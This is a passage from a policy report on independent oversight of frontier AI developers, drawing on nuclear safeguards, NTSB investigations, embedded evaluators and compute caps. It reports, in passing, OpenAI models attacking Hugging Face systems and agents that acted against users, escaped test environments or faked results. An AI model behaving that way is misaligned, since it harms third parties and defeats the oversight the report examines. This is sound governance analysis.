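North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. The deal postponed the disputed inspection, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The right of access gave early warning of the programme but did not stop it. Without the safeguards agreement, nobody would have had samples to compare with North Korea's declaration, and its refusal of the inspection would have broken no rule.

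A joint oversight body for AI could copy the notice periods and protections for secrets used in nuclear safeguards. The accounting of nuclear material would be harder to copy, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but would often have to judge what a model's behaviour in a test means. The choice of inspector therefore matters more in AI than in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA employs the inspectors and pays them from its members' contributions.

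### Testing by government institutes

Governments began asking AI developers for access in 2023. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, leading developers and a group of governments endorsed a plan to test new models before and after release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out its part of the testing.

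Neither pledge specified a type of access or a length of time, and the companies fulfilled them unevenly. According to press reports from April 2024, Google DeepMind had given the British institute some access before a release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet done so for their newest models. Some people in the industry complained about having to repeat the process in every country.

In August 2024 the American counterpart, an institute within the US Department of Commerce, signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published their findings. Agreements that named a recipient had led to this testing within four months, while the general pledges had not done so in a year,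 although the institutes had also had time to hire people who could do the work.

Both institutes have since changed their names, to the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. They have also gained deeper access. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had given the institutes versions of models with some safeguards removed, and internal information about how the safeguards worked. The institutes reported flaws, which the companies then fixed. But the arrangements are voluntary. When NPR looked into evaluation in the autumn of 2026, no law required developers to submit to outside evaluators.

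### The embedded evaluators of 2026

Government testers mostly see a model when it is nearly finished. But on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

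Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, which would work through its AI business Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The evaluators would watch models in training, follow deployment decisions, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

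Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 they had formed a joint group to bring Claude models to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them (Anthropic, 2025). NPR noted that the companies did not address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases about the evaluation work.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. They did not mention Accenture, but its partnership with Anthropic seems too large to meet these conditions. Accenture has the advantage of being large enough to survive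 without Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing a partner whose product it sells to clients.

The signatories also asked for several evaluators at each company, with the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks and direct communication with the company's board. Anthropic has come closest to these conditions in its arrangement with METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported in October that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic's employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

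Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one at the highest. SecureBio is at the lowest, which is for narrow reviews. It is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A standing commitment could use the same levels if it also specified when an evaluator moves up and who decides.

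OpenAI started its programme on 16 November with four outside organisations. METR is examining misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months to find out whether models could work covertly against their developers. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model does what people intend. Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training. The four organisations may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

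The assessors have considerable technical access but much more limited contact with staff. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

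In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The published terms support his conclusion, because evaluators need permission to speak to most staff and so do not have the access an employee has. OpenAI can fairly say that this is a first phase, but it has not committed to a date for the next one.

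### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still negotiating these contracts, it dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with external assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

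The public evidence is not enough to show which account is right, and they may overlap. An employee who sends an evaluator an internal document to explain a risk may be providing information the evaluator needs while also breaking a confidentiality rule. Whatever the reason for these dismissals, other employees at the company could conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

California protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but the law does not list private evaluators as protected recipients. A standing commitment could fill this gap by giving employees the company's written permission to share any safety information with the joint oversight body's staff.

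### Who controls scope, money and publication

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and agree with them on what to examine. If the agreed scope is narrow, an accurate evaluation can still omit the most important risk. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that it had not assessed whether the model follows its intended goals. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

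Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The larger sum makes it less vulnerable to the loss of any one donor. It still relies on developers for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

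Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the whole field, where the same people and charitable donors appear repeatedly. For example, METR and Transluce, two of OpenAI's four assessors, are not entirely independent of each other because a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce.

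The AEF-1 standard includes rules on conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore be negotiating a salary with the company whose model he is testing. A ban on such offers for a year or two after an evaluation would deal with the worst case, but it would not produce a supply of experts without connections. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers.

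The sharpest dispute was over control of publication. Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

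The terms announced since then are better. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest level still need approval to publish. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

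Redactions can still remove much of a report. In November METR published a separate study, begun before the embedding pledge, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He gave two reasons, that the details were commercially sensitive and that they would show competitors how to speed up too. The second reason has some force, since publication could increase the danger METR was measuring. But it does not apply to a joint oversight body that reads the full report in confidence, which is one of the better arguments for having such a body.

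Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face breach and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that, when writing and redacting the report, they had considered the risk that it would deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This is the clearest evidence that dependence on future invitations affects an evaluator's work. Working unpaid or banning share ownership would not remove that dependence, but a standing right of access would, because evaluators could return even if the company disliked their last report.

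### Reporting deadlines and access laws

A joint oversight body also needs to be told about incidents it does not know to ask about. The Australian website in the June 2026 break-in was a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. For three months, OpenAI did not warn officials to check the portal, preserve its records or look for similar intrusions elsewhere. A reporting deadline of 72 hours from the incident would have let them start this work in June.

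Most reporting laws count the deadline from when the company learns of an incident. A company that rarely examines its logs can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Besides a duty to report, a standing commitment needs a duty to monitor, or a right for the oversight body to inspect the logs itself.

Existing American laws would have helped Australia less than their reporting deadlines suggest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. But California's definition mainly covers incidents that injure people or point to a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a statistics portal might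 not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to tell a foreign government. A joint oversight body with members in several countries could receive one report and pass it to the affected country.

Neither state law gives outside evaluators a right to enter a company. The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through experts it appoints, and to demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses.

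US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. A main provision would have the government license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In September, California enacted one law setting up a framework for these organisations and another creating a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both state laws.

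Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promoted the idea and helped draft parts of the federal bill. He argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue may start "rubber-stamping". A licence would help, because an evaluator who approved everything could lose it. But Fathom designed its scheme as a marketplace, and developers who can choose among licensed evaluators may still prefer a lenient one. A joint oversight body could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a common fund.

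## Staff, money, computing power and equipment

A joint oversight body that assigns evaluators itself will have few to choose from outside the AI companies. CNBC reported in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. A body that covers several developers would probably have to borrow experts from those same developers. It would also need a budget, equipment that is ready before an emergency, and some right to use the developers' computing power.

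### Borrowed experts

Secondment is the loan of an employee to another organisation for a fixed time. An engineer seconded from an AI company knows things that an outsider may need weeks to learn, such as where the company keeps its training records and which of its tests are unreliable. She also expects to return to the company and probably owns shares in it. If the oversight body asks her to investigate it, a harsh report could hurt her chances of promotion and reduce the value of her shares. If the body sends her to a rival, she has no reason to be lenient, but she may learn things her employer would like to know.

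The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency with about 400 employees, cannot employ a specialist in every aircraft and engine, so it has relied on borrowed experts for decades. After a crash, it invites the airline, the manufacturers and usually the pilots' union to take part as "parties". Each party sends technical staff, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator to examine the wreckage, read the flight recorders and go through the maintenance records.

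NTSB rules keep lawyers and insurers out of this work. The parties help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the agency's own staff write the analysis and its five board members decide the cause. Courts cannot admit the final report as evidence, according to slides from the National Academies, so a party has somewhat less to lose from it.

The weakness of the NTSB's party system is that the organisations with the largest potential liabilities supply much of the information. Salon (1999) reported that Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, had commissioned the research institute RAND to study the problem. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system worked well under most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage the integrity of an investigation, or appear to. It also found that the NTSB lacked training,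 equipment and facilities. These shortages make the conflict worse, because an investigator who does not understand a component depends on its manufacturer to explain it and may not know what to ask. RAND recommended strengthening the party system rather than abolishing it, and improving the agency's own training and investigative methods.

The crash of USAir Flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994, which killed 132 people, shows why the NTSB accepts the conflict of interest. Boeing, a party to the inquiry, argued that there was more evidence of pilot error than of a fault in its aircraft. But a Boeing engineer noticed in test data that a jammed valve could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. In 1999, after more than four years, the NTSB concluded that such a jam was the most likely cause.

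Defenders of the party system told Salon that every party had a conflict of interest. An airline has a reason to look for faults in the aircraft, and the manufacturer to look for mistakes by the airline, so each checks the other. An AI inquiry that borrows staff only from the developer under investigation would lack this check. A joint oversight body could borrow staff from several developers, but it would have to stop rivals from reading each other's research.

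The NTSB also has legal powers it can use when a party misbehaves. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its inquiry into a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, because Tesla had published information about the crash that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. The inquiry continued, since the agency could still subpoena Tesla's data.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

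The outsiders who investigated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face had no such powers. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible and said so publicly the next day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research for a separate analysis. Both reports appeared on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement.

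Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the outside work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. OpenAI arranged conversations with its staff and supplied data, including about 1,300 transcripts of the models' activity. If the three had divided the transcripts evenly, each would have had to read about 72 a day to finish during their six days on site. They presumably relied on samples, software, or work they did elsewhere.

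Forlini reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, but their own report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end on 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), the inquiry did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that date. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, complained in a September letter to OpenAI that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit".

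Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an AI investigation agency modeled on the NTSB. They wrote that, as far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the breach. The agency could compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It would open an inquiry only when an incident met clear triggers, and would examine only that incident.

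Developers could get part of this without a new law by agreeing on a roster of investigators in advance. If they had done so in June 2026, the oversight body would have had, say, ten people who had already signed confidentiality agreements and passed a check for conflicts of interest. They could have arrived at OpenAI on 22 July with their right of entry settled. The body would have chosen the period to examine, and could have extended it when the evidence pointed to events after 13 July.

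On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR (2026) proposed how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. A roster that promised only office space and interviews would fall short of that. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, so investigators would probably have used a roster regularly.

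A staff roster could not have shortened the week before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know what its models had done. A roster would also help little if every developer listed the same people. By mid-November METR had six researchers inside Anthropic and a place in OpenAI's programme, and it had taken on an inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents, as Tom's Guide reported. If every developer counted METR's staff as its reserve, two emergencies in the same month could leave one company without a team. A body should therefore ask whether each person on its list has promised the same weeks to anyone else.

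### Emergency equipment that several owners share

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out almost all electrical power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Without power, operators could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactors melted down. Trucks carrying generators got stuck in traffic, and workers had trouble connecting the generators that arrived.

A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for losing power indefinitely. A plant must first rely on its installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators that it stores on site, and finally on outside help. The plant owners set up two shared depots for this last stage, the National SAFER Response Centers in Memphis and Phoenix, which opened in 2014.

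Each centre holds five sets of pumps, generators, hoses, cables and other equipment. Four sets should be ready at any time while technicians service the fifth. The centres commit to delivering equipment to any American nuclear plant by road or air within 24 hours of a request. The equipment has standard fittings, and each plant has a written plan naming the delivery point. The owners share the costs, which came to tens of millions of dollars for the initial stock, so no single plant has to buy a complete second set it will probably never use.

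In 2014 the centres carried out trial deliveries by road and air while the regulator's staff observed, and the regulator then accepted the arrangement. No American plant has yet called on the centres in an accident like Fukushima. The trials are weak evidence of how the centres would perform after an earthquake that had also destroyed the roads and the airport.

An AI oversight body could keep a similar stock, including clean computers for examining logs, a secure place to work, and an isolated group of chips large enough to run a copy of a frontier model. Developers would also have to agree on common standards, such as a shared log format and accounts that let investigators sign in at any member company. Without these, investigators could spend their first week learning how one company labels its files.

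The nuclear centres can take a day to deliver because each plant has its own equipment for the first hours. AI developers would need the same arrangement. If a model is breaking into other organisations' systems, the developer must be able to stop it immediately, and the shared equipment can help only with the investigation and repair afterwards.

The plant owners also had strong reasons to pay. Their regulator required them to arrange outside help, and another meltdown anywhere would have threatened public support for all of them. The same shared risk had led them to accept reviews by one another's engineers after an accident in 1979. AI developers may feel less exposed to a rival's accident, and some may expect to gain the rival's customers.

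### Who pays, and by what formula

AI developers have set aside some money for outside safety work, but very little of it goes into a common pool. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, announced an AI Safety Fund that October. The companies and several philanthropists, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, promised more than $10 million for research into testing frontier models. The fund is a useful precedent because rival developers pay into it together. But it awards research grants, and its initial sum would not support a permanent staff of investigators for long.

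Donors have committed $71 million to METR, an independent evaluator, which is about seven times what the developers first put into their shared fund. METR plans to use the money for risk assessments and incident investigations, among other work. The donors have no duty to renew their gifts, and METR has no duty to respond to a joint body's requests.

Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest the largest sum, averaging at least $400 million a year between them over five years. However, an oversight body cannot draw on an expected investment as it could on a deposit. Each company can decide what counts towards the total, and Accenture's spending to build up its own evaluation business could presumably qualify.

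A joint body would need a rule that fixes each member's share of the budget. In a hypothetical example, the body has a yearly budget of $200 million and four members, A, B, C and D, which hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the group's compute. The table compares an equal split with one in proportion to compute, before and after the largest member leaves.

| Developer | Share of compute | Equal split | Proportional split | Equal split without A | Proportional split without A |
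|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $50m | $80m | – | – |
| B | 30% | $50m | $60m | $66.7m | $100m |
| C | 20% | $50m | $40m | $66.7m | $66.7m |
| D | 10% | $50m | $20m | $66.7m | $33.3m |

If the developers split the cost equally, D pays four times as much as A per unit of compute, which might deter a small developer from joining. A proportional split costs D less but leaves the body dependent on A for 40 per cent of its income. The five powers faced a similar choice in 1947, when they argued over whether their contributions should be equal or comparable.

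If A leaves and the body keeps its budget, B's bill under the proportional split rises from $60 million to $100 million. That gives B a reason to leave too, and if it does, C must pay $133 million, more than three times its original share. If the remaining members refuse to make up the difference after A leaves, the budget falls to $120 million, compared with $150 million under the equal split. The body would have fewer models to inspect, but it would still need its permanent investigators and secure computers, so its costs would not fall by the same proportion.

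When the body is deciding whether to investigate one of A's models, A can benefit from this just by hinting that it might leave.

One remedy is to cap each member's share of the budget. The United Nations caps each country's share of its regular budget at 22 per cent, which mainly benefits the United States. In the example, a cap of 30 per cent would reduce A's payment to $60 million, and so the loss if A left. B would still pay $60 million, while C's payment would rise to about $53 million and D's to about $27 million. The smaller members would in effect be paying to make the body less dependent on A. The body could also require a departing member to keep paying for two years, which would remove much of the immediate threat.

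Compute is a reasonable basis for the formula because it roughly tracks how capable and risky a developer's models are likely to be. Casper (2025) calls development cost and compute compelling measures for AI governance, partly because outsiders can verify them, but warns that they need clear accounting standards. Without them, a developer could reduce its bill by renting chips through another company.

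### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

Developers can also contribute compute. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

The wording limited the promise to computing power OpenAI had obtained or arranged by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company acquired more. OpenAI also published no schedule, so it could have supplied a quarter of the total each year or almost nothing until the fourth year.

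Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, although the four-year commitment runs until July 2027. According to press reports that month, which relied on several people familiar with the team, OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for compute and had never come close to supplying the promised share. OpenAI has not published enough about its compute for outsiders to check this.

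OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power, but nobody outside the company could measure whether it delivered. Even the leaders of the team that was promised the computing power could only ask their employer for more. A standing commitment to a joint oversight body would have to state the number of chip-hours, the months in which the body can use them, and who settles disputes. The chips would probably have to stay in the developer's data centres, since a developer is unlikely to send unreleased model weights anywhere else. The body would then need a reserved section that the developer's teams cannot take back when they are short of computing power.

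### Moving compute away from capabilities research

A developer can also promise to limit how it uses its own chips. On 18 November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed such a scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. They want companies to use less compute for research that makes models more capable, and more for serving customers and for safety. The project's earlier article, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested minimum allocations of compute that would change as the government measured the capabilities of frontier models.

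Larsen and Dean would first have companies disclose how they use their computing power. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including the user, chip type and hours of use. It would convert different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents. Staff and AI software would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and estimate how much of the equipment stood idle. The company would publish the totals regularly, and an independent auditor would verify them.

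Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training more capable models, and using the company's own AI models to help with these tasks. Companies would also have to identify the part of their customer service that feeds back into training, for instance when they train a model on customers' conversations.

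The reallocation comes after disclosure. Larsen and Dean give this example of how a company's compute is divided before and after the change, in rounded percentages.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

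Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is a period in which AI systems carry out AI research and so improve their successors faster and faster. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. They write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

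A board would find the proposal easier to accept than a complete halt, because the company can earn money from the compute it moves to customers. But that revenue could pay for more chips, and a percentage cap allows more capabilities research as total compute grows. If the company in the example went from 64 to 15 per cent, it would cut this research by about three-quarters, but it would be doing as much of it as before once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold. A joint oversight body could prevent this by fixing the cap as a number of chip-hours, though companies would resist a limit that did not rise with their investment.

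The estimate also depends on how far compute limits AI research. After studying Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. AI research assistants also need chips, and Larsen and Dean would count that use towards their cap. This finding is therefore stronger evidence against a limit on training compute alone than against their broader cap. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

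To evade the cap, a company might first label as safety research an experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean accept that there are many such edge cases, but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as no company can use its exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. This condition would be hard to meet, because the company's own staff and software would classify the work first, and an auditor would have to understand the research well enough to correct them.

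The auditor would also have to know about every chip. The report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that, with a serious effort, outsiders could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. One of its schemes requires verification hardware inside the data centres. Larsen and Dean modelled a start only six weeks after publication, which would leave no time to build and install this hardware. The first audits would have to rely on company logs, purchase records and perhaps electricity use. These might catch a company that hid an entire data centre, but smaller fraud would be much harder to find.

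The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, objects to slowing down before there is evidence of severe risk. It points out that more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new treatments for diseases. It would first define which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere, for example to new applications, only if it exceeded a threshold. This would avoid a slowdown if the danger never appeared. But it would leave less time to act if the measurements were late, since automated research could already be speeding up.

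IFP's plan would still need a record of what each company does with its chips. Larsen and Dean say the same of nearly every plan for slowing AI development, because a company could otherwise obey a restriction on some of its chips and ignore it on others. Developers could therefore start disclosing how they use their chips while they argue about the cap. A joint oversight body could use the same records to calculate its members' contributions and check whether they supplied the compute they promised.

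### OpenAI's promise to assist another project

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI made a promise that goes further than any cap. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

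OpenAI's Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but does not say who would estimate that chance. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor shared its values and took safety seriously, and a yes would mean giving up its own commercial prospects. The wording fits a race with one clear leader, but when several companies are close together, each can reasonably say that none of the others will get there first.

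OpenAI left the form of assistance to case-by-case agreements. Assistance could mean lending engineers, providing chips, sharing research or stopping its own training runs, and each would require different contracts with staff, investors and suppliers. The other project would also have to want the help, and competition law could prevent it. The clause resembles Article 43 without the special agreements, because it doesn't specify anything OpenAI would have to supply.

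A joint oversight body could make such a promise more usable by deciding when its trigger has been met and by keeping an agreed list of the staff and compute the developer would transfer. OpenAI's investors would probably fight over that list for longer than over the original promise, which required nothing of the company when it was made.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website when the company restructured in 2025, but OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, its board approached Anthropic about a possible merger, according to press reports at the time. Anthropic declined, and no public evidence shows that the board was acting on the Charter.

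## Who can order an intervention, and on what grounds

OpenAI's Charter did not specify who could declare that the condition for helping a rival had been met. A joint oversight body would need an agreed list of the orders it may give and the grounds for each, as well as a rule for deciding when to give them. It would also need a way to correct mistaken orders.

### Seven possible orders

The table lists orders roughly from mildest to most severe. The deadlines are illustrative and assume the developer has prepared in advance.

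| Order | Who must act | How fast | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident or test result | Safety and legal staff | 24 to 72 hours | No, but the body can keep the report confidential |
| Open records to an investigation | Security and research staff | Two days to start, weeks to finish | Access can end, but investigators keep what they have learned |
| Add safeguards | Engineers who run the model | Days to weeks | Yes |
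| Delay release | Senior managers and product staff | At once | Yes, apart from lost sales |
| Restrict internal use | Staff who control employees' accounts | Hours | Yes |
| Halt training | Engineers on duty at the data centre | Hours | Mostly, because training can resume from a saved copy |
| Withdraw a model | Product staff and cloud companies that resell it | Hours to days | Yes, if the developer hosts it |

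Withdrawing a deployed model can do more harm than halting training. Interrupting a training run mostly harms the developer, but a hospital or bank that has built its software on a model may need weeks to replace it. The oversight body could first stop sales to new customers and give existing ones a deadline to replace the model.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order can recall them. The body should therefore require less evidence to delay the publication of weights than to withdraw a model that the developer hosts and can switch off later.

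Developers have recently taken several of these steps voluntarily. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, held back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*.

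Willing companies can evidently do these things, but outsiders have trouble confirming that they have. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A body that orders a halt would need to check the chips or the logs itself.

### If-then commitments

With an automatic trigger, the parties agree in advance that a measured result will lead to a particular order, so nobody has to vote when it occurs. In AI, the usual form is the if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, explained in a 2024 primer. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does.

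The primer calls capability X a tripwire, and its main example is the ability to guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with a model that has this ability could offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not keep the model.

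People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment. It protects those who expect a dangerous capability soon, while people who think the capability will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. Developers also learn which safeguards they will need and can start work on them.

But someone has to measure the capability, and nobody can run the most informative experiment, which would compare how many novices built a weapon in a group with the model and a group without it. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes or, more often, tests of knowledge that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may be dangerous or may have memorised similar answers. Testers can also underestimate a model that would do better with different instructions, extra training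 or more tools.

The primer suggests a buffer, so that the developer must act when tests show the capability is near. The buffer has to be larger than the progress a developer makes between tests. If Anthropic's pace has doubled in a year, as METR estimated, a buffer that once gave six months' warning would now give about three.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind by mid-2024, but each company could rewrite its own, and some later weakened theirs.

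### OpenAI's capability thresholds

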